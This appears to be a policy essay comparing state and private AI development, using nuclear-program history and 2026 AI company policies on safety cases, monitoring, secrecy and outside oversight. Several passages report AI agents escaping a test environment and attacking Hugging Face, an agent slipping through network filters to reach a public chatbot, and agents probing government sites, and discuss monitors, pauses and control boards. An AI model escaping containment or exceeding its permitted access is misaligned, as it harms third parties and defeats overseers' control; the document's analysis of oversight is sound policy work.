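Private AI developers are the baseline for judging a state project, and their record in 2026 is mixed. Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It replaced that policy on February 24, 2026. An executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

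Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons: its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the strictest safeguards would probably need help from national security agencies. The new policy separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also adds nonbinding public safety goals and risk reports every three to six months. By late May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times. A company that writes its own safety rules can improve them quickly but can also drop those that have become burdensome.

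OpenAI paused some of its training after an accident. In July 2026, hundreds of its experimental AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It had also expanded its monitoring, which adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed for the work it covers. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

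Anthropic argued that its safeguards made such a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report, and that both companies were preparing to sell shares on the stock market.

On September 20 an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in the company's network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's safety case for the training run had assumed that this was impossible. A safety case, which has a long history in safety-critical industries, is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given setting (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). OpenAI's case also assumed that monitoring would catch an agent that got out, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation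 of top AI models* (2026). The company's monitors did detect the agent. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused training and evaluation of all its most capable models until October 1.

During that pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigor of those for aircraft or nuclear plants would be hard. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reported that by November, models had to pass a safety review before moving from research to employee use and then to public release, and a central system could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. The company also said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra and other models that needed more time to meet its standards.

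These measures resemble SUBSAFE in some ways, but they differ in who has final authority. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, described in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, then the company's leaders, who also answer to investors for delays, decide. Under SUBSAFE, a manager who answered for delays could not approve an unsafe part alone.

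In November OpenAI invited four outside organizations to examine its safety work. Its chief executive had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that one of the four, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded another safety group, complained that none of the four can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of access exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

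### Does state control help or hurt?

State programs were under pressure even without commercial competition. Plutonium targets at Hanford and Mayak had roughly the same effect as competitors have on an AI company, and their governments could also hide the results. This weakens the argument that a state project is better because it removes commercial pressure, although Anthropic's retreat suggests that this pressure is real, and a government could in principle order every developer to stop at once.

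State control does not necessarily damage safety culture either. The US naval reactor program maintained good safety practice entirely under state control, and SUBSAFE replaced bad practice with good in a state program. The American and Soviet submarine fleets were both state-owned, but their safety results were very different.

| Case | Pressure to hurry | Who could stop unsafe work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
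| Los Alamos, 1946 | Weak | In practice, only the experimenter | One death |
| Hanford, 1944–47 | Strong | Plant managers and the Army | Large routine releases |
| Windscale | Strong | Plant managers | Reactor fire |
| Mayak | Strong | Officials with output targets | Explosion |
| Castle Bravo | Strong | Test commanders | Heavy fallout on inhabited islands |
| US naval reactors | Strong | Rickover's office | No reactor accident |
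| *Thresher* | Strong | Shipyard and fleet managers | 129 deaths |
| Submarines under SUBSAFE | Moderate | Separate technical authority and auditors | No certified submarine lost |

Deadlines alone do not predict which programs had accidents. *Nautilus* was built safely under a deadline, while Slotin died in an accident when he was under little pressure. Having a rival explains even less, because nearly all of these programs had one. The clearest difference is whether someone who was not responsible for output could stop the work. That person also needs to know about the danger. Bravo would have exceeded its predicted yield under almost any organizational structure because the people involved lacked that information.

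Liability is hard to test with these cases, because the people harmed could rarely make a government pay. Some people who lived downwind of the Nevada nuclear tests won a lawsuit against the United States in 1984, but an appeals court reversed the ruling in 1987 because the law protects the government's policy decisions from such claims. Congress created a compensation fund in 1990, decades after most of the exposures.

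A private AI developer faces more legal risk than a state program. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July attack and similar incidents. The state blames them on a culture that puts growth before safety, and says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The allegations are unproven, but California is seeking penalties and a court order requiring better safeguards. It would have been much less likely to get either if the federal government had been running the same agents. Commandeering could therefore remove one source of caution along with the commercial pressure.

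It is also unclear whether the present US government would use its control to slow down. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that in late September, soon after agreeing with Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers, President Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes" because it was well ahead of China. OpenAI, by contrast, paused training while it still had competitors. A president might become more careful once his own project could be to blame for a disaster, though Hanford and Bravo give little reason to count on it.

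These conclusions rest on about ten cases, chosen partly because historians could get the documents. Governments admitted several of the failures only decades later, so programs with good safety records may also have been less safe than they appear. It is also easier to notice that a program lacked a safety authority after an accident than when the program avoided one by luck.

AI also lacks the kind of test that made SUBSAFE possible. An inspector could use an ultrasound probe to find out whether one of *Thresher*'s joints was sound. A separate technical authority in a state AI project could refuse a training run, but it would have no comparable way to test whether the model would behave safely once it was stronger. For now it would have to make pessimistic assumptions about the model, as the physicists did about nitrogen, and approve a run only if the safeguards would still hold.

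## Secrecy and outside checks in state programs

People with the power to stop unsafe work can use it only if they learn of the danger in time. In a secret program, security rules can keep that information from Congress, the courts and even the program's own engineers. The American atomic program is the best-documented test of such rules in a program that tried to hide a technology from a rival state while answering to an elected government.

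### Compartmentalization in the Manhattan Project

Compartmentalization means giving each worker only the information needed for their own task. American officials adopted it for uranium research in 1940, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, and General Groves later enforced it across the Manhattan Project. At Oak Ridge, young women turned dials for months without knowing that their machines separated uranium, so a spy among them could have told Moscow very little.

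The same rule nearly caused an accident there. The physicist Emilio Segrè visited from Los Alamos and saw workers handling large containers of enriched uranium in water. Army officers thought this was safe because the plant would never keep enough uranium for a bomb in one place. They did not know that water slows neutrons, so that a much smaller amount can start a chain reaction. Los Alamos sent the physicist Richard Feynman with a message from its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer: the laboratory could not answer for the plant's safety unless the plant's engineers learned how the material behaved. The Army gave in, and the engineers changed the plant. (Feynman told this story three decades later and liked a good story, but the physics is right.)

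Feynman also supervised young technicians who ran calculations on punch-card machines without knowing what the calculations were for. They finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them about the bomb, they finished nine in three months, partly because they started inventing better methods.

Groves had reasons for the rule besides preventing espionage. As Goldberg (1995) points out in *Groves and the Scientists*, he understood that the scientists' work was crucial but only one of many components. He wanted them to stick to their own tasks. He also wanted to hear about problems, but only if they affected the schedule, and anyone who expected even a day's delay had a duty to telephone him.

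Los Alamos was a partial exception. Oppenheimer insisted that its scientists be free to talk to one another, and he held a weekly meeting for them. In 1944 Segrè's group found that plutonium from the reactors would not work in the planned bomb, and the laboratory reorganized around a different design within weeks. Reorganizing that quickly would have been much harder if each group had known only its own part of the problem.

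### The spies and the senators

Manhattan Project security officers investigated more than 1,500 leaks, about 200 suspected acts of sabotage and about 100 suspected cases of espionage, according to FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). In one case, Protestant ministers in the South were preaching about the energy in uranium-235. Agents traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

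Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union detailed information on the bomb's design. Theodore Hall, the laboratory's youngest scientist, supplied data that confirmed and supplemented it, according to the Department of Energy. Neither man was under suspicion at the time (Los Alamos Daily Post, *AHF*). The project's internal history, written in 1944, wrongly concluded that prompt action had kept any substantial amount of information from getting out. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) reports this conclusion from a newly declassified page of the history. The Army discovered the Soviet spying through Venona, its program for decoding Soviet messages, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Espionage* (2014). The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied the American plutonium bomb.

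Compartments limited what most workers could betray, but some people had to put the pieces together, and Fuchs was one of them. Vetting was not a reliable substitute. Military intelligence advised against employing Enrico Fermi, calling him "undoubtedly a Fascist", and Leo Szilard, supposedly "very pro-German". Both were refugees from fascism, and The New York Review of Books argues that heeding this advice would at least have delayed the bomb. In 1943 a security officer proposed replacing Oppenheimer because of his Communist associations, or at least assigning him bodyguards who would also watch him. Groves had Oppenheimer cleared because he was "absolutely essential to the project".

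By early 1945, the Soviet government knew far more about the atomic bomb than nearly everyone in Congress. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating waste in war spending, asked about the Manhattan Project's Hanford plant. He dropped the matter at the secretary of war's request and learned what the plant was for only after he became president. A few congressional leaders heard about the bomb in 1944 and helped hide its funding in the budget. Newspapers avoided the subject at the government's request, and the one journalist with broad access was writing the project's press releases. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) says the project set the template for later secret programs, including hidden budgets and minimal notice to Congress.

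### The case for secrecy today

Stolen AI model weights could be easier to use than the atomic bomb design that Fuchs gave the Soviet Union. Soviet workers still had to spend years making plutonium, while a thief with a model's weights would need only chips to run it. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and concluded that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable states. It estimated that developing the missing defenses might take about five years.

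RAND's security scale runs from level 1, which is enough to stop amateurs, to level 5, which might stop a top-priority operation by a leading state. An undated talk called *Security* includes a guess that most frontier developers are between levels 2 and 3. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which covers level 5, came out in 2026.

Training methods are harder to protect than weights, because an engineer can explain one in conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimates that better methods halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a thief who stole two years of methods would need only an eighth of the compute for the same performance. Berg and Ho expect only a fivefold gain from pooling a country's chips, so a state that pooled compute without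 securing its methods could give a thief a larger gain than its own.

Their main defense is compartmentalization. At the top level, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Staff may not work on secret methods from home, they face travel restrictions, and they may have to live on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues admit that compartmentalization would be particularly hard in AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several fields. It could be especially bad for safety. A researcher trying to find out why a model deceives its testers might need to know its training data, its design and how training rewarded it. If that information is split across three compartments, she may never find the cause.

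Under the same framework, an organization can compromise by protecting weights and methods at different levels, for example level 4 for weights and level 2 for methods. The weights, which fill terabytes, can stay on a few guarded machines while researchers keep talking to one another, but more methods would leak.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the security consultancy Gladstone AI make the strongest case for secrecy in *America's Superintelligence Project*, which draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists. A former OpenAI researcher told them about two security holes that together would have let someone copy the company's most valuable weights undetected. He said management knew about the holes for months without fixing them. Former special forces operators found that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could shut down a $2 billion data center for at least six months. The Harrises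 argue that theft and sabotage are connected, because a project that loses its secure data center must either stop or move to a less secure one. Much of this evidence is anonymous or redacted, and many of the interviewees were security professionals, who are paid to look for threats.

The Harrises also want deeper background checks, particularly on staff with relatives or money in China, because Beijing can threaten both. They accept that the project would lose some talent as a result, since a large share of frontier AI researchers in the US are Chinese nationals. The files on Fermi and Szilard suggest that investigators who judge people by their origins will also reject some of the people the project most needs.

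The Harrises' own evidence strengthens Forethought's objection that a single project would attract more serious attacks. Everyone they asked agreed that nobody could hide the electricity use of a superintelligence cluster. A lack of publications can also hint at a secret program. Soviet physicists guessed that America had a secret uranium program when well-known names disappeared from scientific journals.

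Whether merging helps depends on what the thief wants. Suppose five companies each have an independent 20 percent chance of losing their weights in a year. The chance that at least one does is 67 percent. If any frontier model would satisfy the thief, a single project is safer if its own risk is below 67 percent. But if the companies' methods differ, a thief who robs one company gets only a fifth of the secrets. A single project with the same 20 percent risk would lose as much on average, but one theft would take all the secrets.

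### Atomic energy in peacetime

Congress debated the future of the atomic program in late 1945, after Hiroshima had revealed its existence. Time reported that Groves told senators the country should keep making bombs "under complete governmental control", and that the chemist Irving Langmuir warned that secrecy would not save the United States. Scientists who had left the project successfully lobbied against a bill that would have given military officers a large role. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the program under the Atomic Energy Commission, which had five civilian members.

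The act also made nearly all information about atomic weapons and nuclear fuel secret unless the Commission released it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1950 the Commission objected to Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb, and *Scientific American* had to destroy 3,000 printed copies, though Bethe had used published information.

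No comparable law covers AI, but a state project might not need one to classify its research. The usual rules let officials classify information that the government owns or controls, or that a contractor produces for it. Commandeering a developer could bring most of its research under those rules.

Secrecy also protected the Commission from embarrassment. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the atomic program injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, most of them without informed consent. In an April 1947 memo, the Commission ordered staff to keep secret any document on human experiments that might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. The full story became public in the 1990s.

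Congress set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber, to oversee the Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", a stronger duty than most agencies had. But in its first years the committee did not ask how many bombs the country had, and its leaders usually wanted more bombs.

The committee could still be an effective check. In 1960 some of its members toured NATO bases in Europe and saw American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft with a single American sentry on guard. Their secret report helped persuade President Kennedy to order coded locks for such weapons in 1962. The public knew nothing about the problem, so an oversight body can evidently work in secret if it has full access and is not responsible for production.

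The Commission had a conflict of interest of its own after 1954, when Congress told it to promote private nuclear power as well as regulate it. In 1956 its safety advisers doubted that anyone had shown a planned reactor near Detroit to be safe. The Commission withheld their report and approved construction anyway. One commissioner told Congress, which in 1957 required public reports and hearings for such reactors. (The reactor partly melted in 1966.)

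In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission into a development agency and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The split helped people who lived near private power plants more than those near the state's own weapons plants, where the state mostly continued to regulate itself. Congress did not create an outside safety board for the weapons plants until 1988, 42 years after the original Atomic Energy Act.

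### What happened to dissenters

As the danger of a German bomb faded, many Manhattan Project scientists began instead to fear what would follow the war (Byers, 2002, *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*). The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, when it was clear that Germany had no bomb. Security officers accused him of spying, and he had to promise not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

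The Franck Report, signed in June 1945 by seven scientists in Chicago led by James Franck, proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on a city, and warned that a surprise attack would start an arms race. Four senior physicists advising the government answered within days that no demonstration was likely to end the war. In July, Szilard and 69 others petitioned Truman. Groves held the petition until the bomb was on its way, and Truman never saw it. According to the Department of Energy, Groves thought Szilard "at best as troublesome and at worst as an enemy agent".

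Nobody can know whether a demonstration would have worked, and the four physicists may have been right. But the dissenters could appeal only to the officials they disagreed with, because telling a senator or a newspaper would have been a crime.

The next major dispute took place inside the system. In October 1949, after the first Soviet test, the Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash program for the hydrogen bomb. They doubted that the existing design would work, and most of them thought the weapon could become a tool of genocide. Truman overruled them in January 1950. Calculations later showed that the advisers were right about the design, but two physicists found a better one in 1951.

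In December 1953 the Commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance, after a former staff director of the Joint Committee wrote to the FBI that he was probably a Soviet agent. A three-member board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because his lack of enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb had disturbed the majority. The commissioners also voted against him, four to one, but cited his character and associations instead. Groves had known about most of those associations in 1943. In 2022 the energy secretary voided the decision because the process had been unfair.

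In a classified AI project, a researcher who loses her clearance loses her job and may be unable to explain the dispute in public. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that an employee appeals board may not review the reasons for denying a clearance. Congress has since banned revoking clearances in retaliation, but the executive branch still handles most appeals.

### Outside checks on AI companies in 2026

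AI companies face several outside checks, though most are weaker than those on airlines or drugmakers. The table's last column is a judgment about what would happen if a state project classified its work.

| Check | What it does in 2026 | In a classified project |
|---|---|---|
| System cards | Developers publish a new model's abilities and test results | Mostly lost |
| Independent evaluators | Outside groups test models and review safety claims | Possible with cleared staff, but with few public reports |
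| State law | California requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Cannot bind federal agencies, might partly bind contractors |
| EU law | Developers that sell in Europe must assess and reduce major risks | Little force over a model that nobody sells there |
| Whistleblower rules | Protect some employees who report dangers | Survive for reports to inspectors general and Congress |
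| Courts | Hear suits by states, customers and victims | Survive, but the government can withhold evidence |
| The press | Publishes leaks and employees' accounts | Survives, but sources risk prison |

Courts have often trusted the government's claims about secrecy. In 1948 a bomber carrying secret equipment crashed in Georgia, and three of the victims' widows sued. The Air Force refused to hand over the accident report. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court accepted, without looking at the report, that withholding it could protect military secrets. Around 2000 a victim's daughter found the declassified report, which had a lot of detail about poor maintenance but little about the secret equipment.

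The press has been a somewhat better check on state secrecy. In 1979 a judge stopped *The Progressive*, a small magazine, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case six months later, after another publication had printed similar information. But the article's writer had worked out the design from public sources, which would be hard to do for a training run inside a guarded data center.

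Victims of attacks by AI agents can alert the developer, a check that is easily overlooked. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, for example, and OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face. If agents from a secret state project attacked a company, the company might not know whom to contact, and officials might prefer to let it blame a foreign government.

Of the outside checks, evaluators could probably retain the most value under secrecy. The Kennedy-era locks on nuclear weapons show that a few outsiders with clearances can find a serious fault. METR can publish its disagreements with Anthropic and note where the company has censored METR's report. But if officials ignored a cleared evaluator's warning, the evaluator could at most tell Congress.

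### Seven safety features

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse draws on interviews with experts to propose replacements for some of these checks. The first four features would work together during a training run:

1. Before the run, the technical team presents a safety case to a civilian board of experts, which must approve it by a supermajority.
2. During the run, any technical worker who suspects an extreme and imminent danger can have it stopped through one designated colleague. That colleague has no contact with the model, so that it cannot talk him or her out of stopping.
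3. Within an hour, the worker explains the concern to an internal audit team and a separate risk-monitoring team. A longer pause needs more senior approval, and the board decides whether to resume.
4. The risk team estimates the chance of catastrophe before each new stage, such as using the model inside the project or giving it access to more systems. The board votes again each time.

The other three features concern rivals and automation. An intelligence office would track China's progress and plan for crises, including a coup by insiders. A separate project would develop ways to verify an international agreement to limit AI. A written plan would limit how much research the project could hand over to AI, since a thirtyfold speedup in research could require thirty times as many hours of human review.

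| Feature | Closest precedent | How the precedent fared | Does it need Congress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and dissent channels | CRITIC, an alert system for urgent intelligence | Cut delivery to the White House from 9.5 hours to under one | For stronger whistleblower protection |
| Emergency pauses | The cord that lets Toyota workers stop a production line | Works in factories | No |
| Board with binding powers | The NRC and the weapons-plant safety board | Binding over private reactors, advisory over weapons plants | Yes |
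| Audit and risk monitoring | Inspectors general | Find waste and misconduct, but presidents can fire them | For a special inspector general |
| Intelligence and crisis planning | Wartime estimates of the German bomb | Poor | No |
| Verification project | Joint US-Soviet measurements of nuclear tests in 1988 | Worked | Mainly for money |
| Limits on automated research | None | Untested | No |

CRITIC is a good precedent for fast reporting but not for dissent, since officials rarely punish someone for reporting a foreign threat quickly. The NRC's process for employees who disagree with a safety decision is a better model for dissent. A three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews the case, and the employee can appeal. Hastings-Woodhouse would add a representative to speak for the dissenter, because fear of retaliation has kept people from using such channels.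 In a compartment of ten people, though, colleagues could easily guess who had complained.

Some Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the program's incautious pace on wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress. The intelligence office addresses this kind of failure. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep it separate from the people building AI, who might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify haste. But the officials who read the office's reports would also have reasons to exaggerate that progress.

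The board matters most, because the American programs with the best safety records had someone outside production who could say no. It also has the weakest precedent of these features in a state weapons program. Congress gave the NRC binding power over private companies, but the safety board for the government's weapons plants can only make recommendations, which the energy secretary may reject. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the AI board more authority over a state project than any civilian body has had over American weapons production. Congress might well refuse to do that during a race with China.

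A statute might not be enough to keep the board independent either. In January 2025, President Trump fired more than a dozen inspectors general without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A judge later ruled the firings unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general. That June, Trump fired a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission without giving a cause. If he could do the same to members of the AI board, they would know that they might be fired for voting against a training run.

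A president could introduce several of the other features by order, without Congress, but he or a successor could abolish them just as quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for models far stronger than today's. A board that followed her rules strictly would therefore have to stop the project at some point, which would test its independence more than any routine audit.

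### Who controls the project

Secrecy makes concentrated power harder to check. The Harrises point out that security requires a small group to control superintelligence, while preventing abuse requires more people to know what the group is doing. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and its leaders could not have made a bomb without most of them. If AI does most of the research, a project's leaders might need only a few people, so fewer could refuse to cooperate or warn others.

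Aschenbrenner replies that an elected government is still more accountable than a company. The Harrises' interviews offer some support. A former OpenAI researcher told them that the board's function was "to pretend to oversee the company", though some current employees disagreed. Only shareholders can elect or remove most corporate boards. The atomic program also offers evidence for elected control. After Nagasaki, Truman ordered that nobody drop another atomic bomb without his approval, and in 1948 he refused to hand the bombs over to the military.

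But OpenAI answers to California, the courts, its customers and the press as well as its board, and a state project would escape many of these outside checks. A fair comparison would be between a weak board with outside checks and a strong president with few. Voters can punish a president only for what they know, and only every four years, whereas a frontier training run can take 100 days. The Harrises themselves worry that a political appointee in charge of the project could hold more power than any leader in history.

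One proposal for checks within the project would require the leaders responsible for strategy, security and control of the AI to each approve major decisions. It would also bar anyone from using a very persuasive model alone. Both rules resemble the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, under which no one may handle a bomb alone. Overseers would talk to researchers directly, because some companies already use their policy staff to filter what officials hear.

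The two-person rule protects mainly against a rogue officer and does little to constrain a president, who can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. Hastings-Woodhouse's board would not constrain a president's use of AI either, because she limits it to technical safety and leaves how the government uses its AI to the wider political system. A stronger rule would give someone outside the executive branch, such as a joint committee of Congress, one of the keys needed to start a large training run or put a model to a new use. The atomic committee never had such a key, and a president would probably challenge the rule in court as an intrusion on the commander in chief's powers.
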